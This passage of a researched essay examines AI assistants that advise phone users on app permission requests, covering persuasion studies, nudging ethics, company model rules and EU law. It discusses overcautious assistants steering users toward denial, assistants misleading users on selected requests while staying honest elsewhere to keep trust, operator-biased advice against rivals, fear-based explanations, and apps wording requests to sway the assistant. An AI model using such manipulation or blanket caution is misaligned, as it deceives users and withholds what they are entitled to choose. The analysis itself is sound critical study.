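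One refusal resembles the firm ones in the permission study. When the chatbot asked for a work password, a participant answered that company policy forbade sharing it. The chatbot's reason didn't address that policy, and the chatbot dropped the subject.

The permission assistant itself needed personal information, because GPT-4o could not personalize its advice without each participant's privacy statement. Such a statement can improve an assistant's advice, but it also reveals which reassurance the participant would want to hear.

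### Explanations written to defend wrong answers

An explanation for a wrong answer can sound as good as one for a right answer. In *When AI Persuades*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) showed more than 200 people an AI's answers to questions in subjects such as medicine, business, law and mathematics. Some answers were wrong, and the researchers had a language model write explanations to make those look credible. They varied the type of reasoning, the evidence, the tone and the layout, and asked people how much they trusted each answer.

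People trusted wrong answers with these explanations almost as much as correct answers with honest explanations. Trust held up best when the explanation read like an expert's, with citations or statistics, a neutral tone and the kind of reasoning normal in that subject. It fell sharply when the style didn't suit the subject. Most participants based their trust on the explanation itself rather than on the facts or their view of the AI.

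Judging advice by how convincing it sounds offers little protection here, because people expect good advice to have neutral wording and relevant evidence. People seem somewhat able to resist a hard sell, as in the experiment by Marusich and colleagues, but much less able to resist a calm explanation that includes a number.

People were harder to mislead in mathematics and law, which depend more on logic, than in medicine and business, which depend more on facts. This matches the law-school test, where people could check the AI's argument. Phone users can't check what a company does with their data, and a promise about how the company would handle it raised approval the most in the wording experiment. A dishonest assistant would therefore be most persuasive with claims about how companies handle data.

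Fan and colleagues also tracked trust over a series of questions. The latest explanation affected trust much more than earlier ones did. Trust declined gradually when people kept noticing misleading explanations, and recovered after a run of honest ones. If this holds for permissions, an assistant could mislead people about a few valuable requests and keep their trust by being honest about the rest.

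### Who decides what the assistant recommends

GPT-4o's advice leaned toward denying partly because the researchers told it to err on the side of caution. A company could as easily tell an assistant to keep features working whenever possible. A rough calculation shows how much this instruction could matter. Participants denied 56% of requests on their own. Suppose an assistant argued against every denial, and people gave in as often as they did in the study (27%). Denials would fall to:

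56% − 56% × 27% = 41%

If it argued against every approval instead, and people gave in 61% of the time, denials would rise to:

56% + 44% × 61% = 83%

The same people would deny either two fifths or five sixths of the requests, depending on the instruction. Both results are probably exaggerated, because they depend on treating agreement as all or nothing and on assuming that people would give in just as often on requests where GPT-4o had seen no reason to contradict them. But even a fraction of that difference would be worth a lot to a company that earns money from data.

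The company best placed to run such an assistant often has an interest in what users choose. Google makes Android, sells advertising and runs an app store that depends on developers. It tells developers to ask only for what they need, but Elbitar and colleagues describe its guidance on timing and explaining requests as a way to minimize denials. A phone maker could also have reasons to be too strict. For example, it might advise people to deny location access to a rival's map app while recommending its own. Advice to deny would look protective whether it was honest or self-serving.

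Users can't detect this from a single explanation, because the reasons for denying a rival's request may all be true. It would show up only in a comparison of many requests. An outside auditor could repeat the test of phone agents that changed only the app's name, using the operator's apps and its competitors'. If the advice changed with the owner, the stated reasons about data and features would not fully explain it.

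Telling people about the operator's intentions may also help. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) tested this in Britain in July 2026. Participants all talked with the same chatbot, which argued for an assigned position, and only the notice beside it varied. Telling people that the chatbot was meant to persuade them reduced its effect on their views. The experiment concerned opinions on public issues, and the notice came from the researchers, who had no reason to hide anything. A company that profits from persuasion has less reason to provide such a notice.

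### Apps that try to persuade the assistant

Even an honestly run assistant depends on the information apps give it. Help Net Security notes that the permission study used only plain requests, with no hostile prompts or attempts to push the model toward unsafe advice. The researchers chose well-known apps and described each situation themselves. In practice, developers would soon learn which descriptions get a favorable recommendation, just as they can learn which phrases get users to tap "allow".

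Plausible purposes seem to have influenced some of the models even when nobody intended it, as with WhatsApp's offer to delete blurry photos. A dishonest app could give such a purpose for every request and promise that no data leaves the phone. If the assistant accepted the promise and repeated it in its explanation, users would take the app's claim for independent advice. In the 2021 experiment, which had no assistant, more than a third of the participants already mistook the developer's words for the operating system's.

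## When is it acceptable for an AI to steer people toward caution?

An assistant that has no commercial interest in the answer and that no app has fooled can still lean toward denying requests, as GPT-4o did after Groschupp and colleagues told it to err on the side of caution. Suppose someone joins a social app and taps a button to find friends, and the app asks for their contacts. They want the feature, but the assistant advises them to deny the request. They can still allow it, but some people who would have tapped allow will now tap deny.

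### The case for steering

People share more data than they consider necessary. Wu and colleagues had 205 Americans train an imaginary personal assistant by telling it which data it could share for tasks such as booking a flight. A quarter of the permission questions included data that the task didn't need. Participants also picked out the data they thought a task required. They shared unneeded data 78% of the time when they wrongly thought it was necessary, and 38% of the time when they correctly thought it was unnecessary.

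The 38% figure is the best evidence that people over-share by their own standards, but not every case was a mistake. Participants over-shared the name of their workspace in a chat tool such as Slack 89% of the time, which probably did little harm. They withheld their Social Security number 46% of the time, even though the task required it. Much of the over-sharing may therefore involve data that people don't mind sharing, and steering them away from it would protect very little.

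An AI assistant can't really stay out of the decision. *Nudges for Privacy and Security* (Acquisti, Adjerid and colleagues, 2017), a research review, points out that no interface is neutral. Someone has to decide which button comes first and what the pop-up says. A social app has usually explained why users should share their contacts before it asks for them, so an assistant that says nothing leaves the user with only the app's reasons.

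Designers can't avoid influencing people, but this is a weaker justification for steering them toward caution than it seems. Designers have to put one fact before another, but they don't have to aim for a particular answer, for example by telling the model to lean toward denial when it is unsure.

Steering can also leave people free to choose. *Nudging Privacy* (Acquisti, 2009) uses the example of birth dates on social networks, which are hardly secret but can help someone work out an American's Social Security number. A strict rule would ban people from posting them, and a more usable site would make the setting easier to find. Soft paternalism, which steers people without taking away any option, would show users how many others can see the date and what those people could do with it. It could also hide the date by default. An assistant that explains what an app could do with someone's contacts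 is steering in much the same way.

*Nudging Privacy* accepts that privacy nudges may exploit the same biases that lead people to over-share, but to make them more cautious. Many objections to steering start from this use of people's biases.

### Better off by whose judgment, and when?

In *Nudge*, Thaler and Sunstein answer the charge of paternalism by saying that steering should make people better off "as judged by themselves". By that standard, the advice in the friend-finding case has to serve what this user cares about, including finding friends, rather than the designer's own preference for privacy.

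The condition doesn't settle which of a person's judgments matters. A user might write in a privacy statement that they keep their contacts to themselves, then tap the button to find friends, agree with the assistant's reasons for caution, and wonder a month later why the app feels empty. None of these obviously reflects their real preference. According to *Nudging Privacy*, people value their data very differently depending on whether they are thinking about protecting it or selling it.

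People's agreement just after reading the explanation, like the 61% in the permission study, is the weakest evidence of what they want. If it were enough to justify a nudge, any nudge that persuaded people would be acceptable.

Checking the advice later would be fairer. After a month, the assistant could remind the user that it had advised against sharing their contacts with an app, list what the app would have collected and the feature the user had gone without, and offer to reverse the choice with one tap. If many people reversed it, the advice would have failed Thaler and Sunstein's condition that a nudge should make people better off by their own judgment.

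### The designer's idea of risk

The neutral-sounding advice to "err on the side of caution" assumes that the risk is losing privacy and that losing a feature matters little. Someone who has just moved to a city where they know nobody may reasonably see losing the feature as the greater risk, so the cautious choice for them might be to share.

Asking people what they care about, as supporters might suggest, helps only if their answers change the advice. In the permission study, the answers didn't change the advice on Instagram's camera request. An assistant that gives the same cautious advice on millions of phones would spread one company's idea of risk to far more people than a cautious friend could reach.

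Refusals also have downsides for people, and the earlier results on automatic systems show how quickly unnecessary refusals add up. When the assistant only gives advice, those downsides affect the people who follow it. Even so, if the assistant advises against nearly everything, its warnings become useless because they no longer distinguish an address book from a wallpaper setting.

An assistant that gives everyone the same true reason for caution can still treat some people unfairly, because caution is harder for some than for others. Mersinas, Bada and Furnell's *Cybersecurity behavior change* includes justice among its ethical principles for interventions that try to change people's security behavior, alongside autonomy, transparency, privacy, doing good and avoiding harm. When Netflix requests microphone access, advice to use the volume buttons is sensible for most people, but it doesn't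 help someone who has trouble pressing them.

### Other people's data

Someone who answers a pop-up about sharing their contact list also decides for the people on it, whose names and numbers would be shared. Thaler and Sunstein's condition covers only the person choosing, so it doesn't settle how much those other people should matter. Experts in focus groups held by Xu and colleagues raised a similar worry about a "tragedy of the commons", in which privacy choices that suit each person may still harm everyone collectively.

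An assistant can justifiably press harder for caution when a choice could harm other people than when it affects only the user, provided it is open about whom it is protecting. For example, it could say that an app would also receive the phone numbers of the user's friends, who haven't agreed to this. The user can then decide how much that matters. If the assistant instead presents the problem as a danger to the user, it hides the real reason for its advice.

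A nudge may also be the wrong tool for this problem. Zuiderveen Borgesius distinguishes rules that help people choose from rules that protect them whatever they choose, and argues that lawmakers should consider banning practices that society would be better off without. If it is wrong for apps to copy whole address books, a ban would protect everyone, while advice would protect only the contacts of people who read and followed it.

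### When influence becomes manipulation

The political theorist Robert Goodin defined manipulation in 1980 as deceptive influence that leads people to act against their presumed will. Some later philosophers agree that manipulation is hidden but don't require it to go against what people want, so on their view someone can be manipulated into a better decision.

Suppose an assistant also chooses the stories in someone's news feed. It shows them an accurate report about leaked address books an hour before they are likely to set up a social app, and they then deny the app's request for contacts. The decision may be a good one, but they can't allow for the assistant's influence because they don't know about it. If the assistant had said "I'd deny this", they could have discounted the advice, as people do with a friend who worries about everything.

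An open recommendation therefore passes this test easily. But users may still not know that the assistant was instructed to lean toward denial, which facts the explanation leaves out, or why the designers chose its wording.

Sunstein has objected that "hidden" is too vague to define manipulation. Governments put frightening pictures on cigarette packets without explaining the psychology that makes them work. A reasonable answer is that smokers can guess roughly why the pictures are there, and that an influence is hidden when its real purpose would surprise people. By that standard, a general phone assistant should tell users that it favors privacy, because they have no reason to expect it, but a product sold as a privacy guard need not. One line would be enough, such as "When I'm unsure, I suggest denying."

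Sunstein defines an influence as manipulative to the extent that it doesn't sufficiently engage people's capacity to reflect and deliberate. It is hard to decide what counts as sufficient for a pop-up that people usually answer in seconds.

Klenk (2021) argues in *(Online) manipulation* that manipulation need not be hidden but is always careless, meaning that manipulators don't care whether their method helps people see the reasons that bear on the choice. This account helps in judging AI-written explanations because it focuses on what the developers optimized. One team might test 20 wordings and keep the one that produces the most denials. Another might keep the one after which most people can correctly state both the risk and what they would lose. Both wordings could be true, but only the second team checked whether people understood the choice.

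### Advice made for one person

Hidden influence is harder to notice when an AI assistant writes a different warning for each person, because a user has nothing to compare theirs with and an auditor needs records of what the assistant told everyone else. When everyone sees the same warning, journalists, rivals and regulators can read it and complain.

Researchers still have good reasons to tailor nudges. In *Nudge me right*, Peer, Egelman and colleagues argue that password nudges have had limited effects because they were designed for an average person, and propose matching nudges to people's decision-making styles. Tailoring also lets an assistant respect people's preferences, which it can't do by giving everyone the same answer.

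I think an AI can acceptably fit its recommendation to what a person wants, but not its message to whatever will persuade them. It can advise a private person to keep their contacts private. It should not tell an anxious person a frightening story and give a competitive person a statistic about their peers to get both to deny access. Using simpler language for someone who struggles with technical terms is acceptable because it helps them judge the advice.

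Being open about a nudge may weaken it less than designers fear. In *The Nudge Puzzle*, Zimmermann and Renaud (2021) found that making a nudge toward secure choices more transparent by adding information doesn't necessarily weaken it, though the effects of all the nudges faded in their follow-up. In the British chatbot experiment, a notice about the chatbot's aim did reduce persuasion. But influence that disappears once people know about it is the kind that most needs justification.

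Renaud and Zimmermann's *Ethical guidelines for nudging in information security & privacy* draws general principles for ethical nudging from the wider literature and applies them to security and privacy. A common condition is that a nudge should benefit the person it steers rather than its designer. That rules out a phone maker using warnings against its rivals, but it doesn't settle whether a well-meaning assistant may exaggerate for the user's own good.

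### Three reasons for keeping contacts private

In the friend-finding case, whether to share contacts is a matter of taste, so the assistant can't justify its methods by pointing to a right answer. Suppose that the app copies the whole address book and that users can also search for friends by username. The assistant could give any of these reasons:

| Explanation | What the user can't see |
|---|---|
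| "You can search for friends by username. Allowing access would copy everyone's number to the company." | Little that matters to the choice |
| "Allowing access would copy everyone's number to the company." | Whether there is anything to say for allowing it |
| "Criminals could use your contacts to target your family." | That this is very unlikely |

The first explanation gives the user a fact they can check and another way to get most of what they want. If they find searching by name tedious and allow access anyway, the assistant has still done its job. On an iPhone, it could also mention that people can now share only selected contacts, which may suit this user better than allowing or denying full access.

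The second explanation is true but one-sided. All short explanations leave something out, so what matters is whether the missing fact could change this person's answer. The user already knows that refusing makes it harder to find friends, since they tapped the button themselves. They probably don't know that Android stops showing the request after a second refusal, and leaving that out makes denying look easier to undo than it is. Developers could test for one-sidedness by having the model write the best honest case for allowing, at the same length. If that case often surprises users, the original explanation left out something important.

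The third explanation is technically true because it says "could", but it makes an unlikely event feel likely, and the user can't correct for that without knowing the real odds. It counts as manipulation under each account because the exaggeration is hidden, fear replaces reflection, and whoever wrote it didn't care whether the user understood the risk. Even if the user is better off without the app, they will have made the decision based on a false picture of the risk.

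Fear is sometimes appropriate. Someone hiding from a violent former partner may have good reason to fear an app that suggests their new account to people who have their number. A calm sentence about data collection would understate the risk to them.

### Following people's own preferences instead

An assistant could avoid pushing its own view by predicting what each person would choose. Wu and colleagues built such a system with OpenAI's o3-mini model. Its inputs were a person's age, education, experience with AI, privacy attitudes and earlier permission choices, plus predictions based on people who had made similar choices. It matched people's decisions 85.1% of the time overall, and 94.4% of the time on the 25.9% of decisions where it was most confident.

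The system's 85.1% accuracy compares with 69% for allowing everything, since participants had allowed 5,244 of the 7,563 decisions in the test. The test counted only requests that people answered with "always share" or "never share", and left out those where they wanted the assistant to ask again. Without any earlier choices to learn from, the system scored 66.9%, slightly worse than allowing everything. With choices from one to four tasks, it scored 77.7%.

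Its accuracy varied between users, averaging 69.7% among the fifth it predicted worst and only 49% for one person whose choices varied a lot between areas of life. Overall, it would have shared 15.2% of the data that people had refused to share. It also tended to follow predictions based on similar users when those predictions were wrong, so it would sometimes apply other people's preferences to someone whose own were unusual.

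The preferences it learned were also influenced by steering. Wu and colleagues first asked participants how much privacy mattered to them, because earlier research had found that such questions make people more careful. They also placed a warning beside every permission question that the assistant or its tools might collect unnecessary data. Both are sensible ways to get thoughtful answers, but they also nudge people toward caution.

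More basically, a system that predicts and copies people's choices would also copy their mistakes. People shared 78% of the unneeded data that they mistakenly thought was necessary, and an explanation could correct that mistake. When people knowingly shared unnecessary data, there may be no mistake to correct, and following their choice is more respectful than arguing with it. An assistant could therefore generally follow predicted preferences and speak up when the person seems to have a fact wrong.

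Silent prediction is also harder to object to than advice, because people can reject a bad reason they read but may never learn that their assistant decided to share their contacts. An assistant that follows predictions would need to keep a record people can read, and to ask them now and then whether their views have changed.

### What potential users and experts say

In the focus groups Xu and colleagues described, held in 2023 and 2024, the experts, mostly legal scholars, feared that commercial providers would use nudges to steer people's privacy choices toward the provider's interests and away from their own. The potential users saw an assistant partly as protection against manipulation, because it wouldn't accept cookie banners out of fatigue.

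Much of the discussion was about who should run the assistant. All the groups distrusted large technology companies because of their record on privacy. Users rejected start-ups because a large company might buy them, and charities because they depend on their funders. Public bodies seemed more trustworthy, but some participants worried about government paternalism and about authoritarian states turning the assistants into surveillance tools. Some users concluded that a commercial assistant under EU oversight was the realistic choice.

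Experts thought the assistant should be free and compared it to public healthcare. Users were willing to pay between €0.99 and €15 a month, but only if it clearly protected them better than having no assistant. Some saw no need for it because making these decisions themselves had never noticeably harmed them. That is a fair objection to the claim that everyone needs steering, although harm from shared data is often hard to notice.

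Participants also wanted the assistant to explain why it had treated two companies with similar privacy statements differently, which would expose some of the bias a single explanation can hide. Users worried that if one assistant dominated, its view of privacy would make other views seem illegitimate. The experts wanted people to remain free not to use an assistant, and feared that this would become unrealistic if everyone came to rely on assistants.

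American users seem more willing to hand over control. In *From Fragmentation to Integration*, Xu and Li (2026) interviewed 12 people and surveyed 116 about nine ideas for AI privacy agents, presented as short illustrated stories. In the three favorites, the agent cleaned up data that people had already shared, acting partly or entirely by itself. Respondents trusted the AI's accuracy more than their own efforts. The Dutch groups, in contrast, didn't want an assistant to act without approval. The difference may come from the tasks as much as the countries, because deleting old posts is tedious, while deciding about a new request feels like a choice. Xu and Li also cite earlier studies in which people often found privacy nudges intrusive.

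### The AI companies' own rules

The 2025 versions of the Model Spec, OpenAI's public document on how its models should behave, prohibit a model from steering users in pursuit of its own agenda. OpenAI counts concealing relevant facts and selective emphasis as forms of steering. If a user's plan seems to conflict with their goals, the model should say so, then respect whatever the user decides. In the friend-finding case, it could advise once against sharing contacts and then leave the matter alone.

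Under the new constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026, Claude may change people's minds by legitimate means, such as evidence, sound arguments, and accurate, relevant appeals to emotion. It may not exploit psychological weaknesses or biases, or create a false impression through technically true statements or selective emphasis. If Claude wants to influence someone in a way it wouldn't be comfortable telling them about, it should treat that as a warning sign of manipulation. Anthropic also notes that Claude talks with so many people that nudging them toward its own views could affect society far more than one person doing the same.

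Both documents allow the explanation that mentions username search but not the frightening one. The one-sided explanation breaks Anthropic's rule if it leaves a false impression. Whether it breaks OpenAI's rule is less clear, because the agenda might come from the company that built the assistant and told the model to be cautious. Taken literally, Anthropic's rule also excludes the kind of nudge described in *Nudging Privacy*, which uses people's biases for their own good, and Anthropic makes no general exception for protective aims.

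These are companies' rules for their own models. They don't bind a phone maker that uses someone else's model, and a user who receives a misleading warning can't sue under them.

### What the law covers

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned some AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the technique materially distorts people's behavior, or aims to, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also lead them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and that decision must cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to them or others. Companies that break the ban face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

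A frightening warning about contacts might meet every condition of the ban except the last, because having to search for friends by name isn't significant harm. In unusual cases, protective advice could cause significant harm, for example if an assistant scared someone with diabetes into blocking notifications from the app that warns them of low blood sugar. Even then, the ban doesn't cover honest advice with a good reason, because it isn't manipulative or deceptive, although it could still be dangerously wrong.

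Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company that relies on someone's consent to use their data must show that the consent was freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and people must be able to withdraw it as easily as they gave it. An assistant that misleads someone into allowing access could therefore leave the app's company without valid consent. People can refuse for any reason or none, so the consent rules don't cover an assistant that steers them toward refusing.

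The GDPR also supports the assistant's best argument about contacts, because users can't consent on behalf of the people in their address book. A company that processes those people's data needs some other legal ground. If the assistant reads someone's privacy statement, the GDPR requires the company that runs the assistant to tell them how it uses the statement and to collect no more data than it needs.

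The EU's Digital Services Act forbids online platforms from designing their interfaces in ways that deceive or manipulate users, or otherwise materially impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. The ban doesn't require significant harm, and it would apply to pressure toward caution as much as to pressure toward sharing. But it applies only to services that spread users' content to the public, such as social networks and app stores, so an assistant built into a phone usually falls outside it. It also exempts the smallest companies and practices that the GDPR or the EU's consumer law on unfair commercial practices already covers.

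| EU rule | Could it reach misleading advice to allow? | Could it reach misleading advice to deny? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, ban on manipulation | Yes, if significant harm is likely | Yes, but denial rarely causes such harm |
| GDPR, conditions for consent | Yes, because the consent may be invalid | No |
| Digital Services Act, deceptive design | Only on an online platform, and where other law doesn't apply | The same |

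Consumer law is the most likely of these to apply to a misleading warning that serves a business. A phone maker that exaggerated the dangers of a rival's map app to win users for its own could be committing an unfair commercial practice. A company that exaggerates a small risk only because it thinks people should be more careful will probably break none of the three rules in the table, even when the same exaggeration to encourage sharing would leave the app without valid consent.
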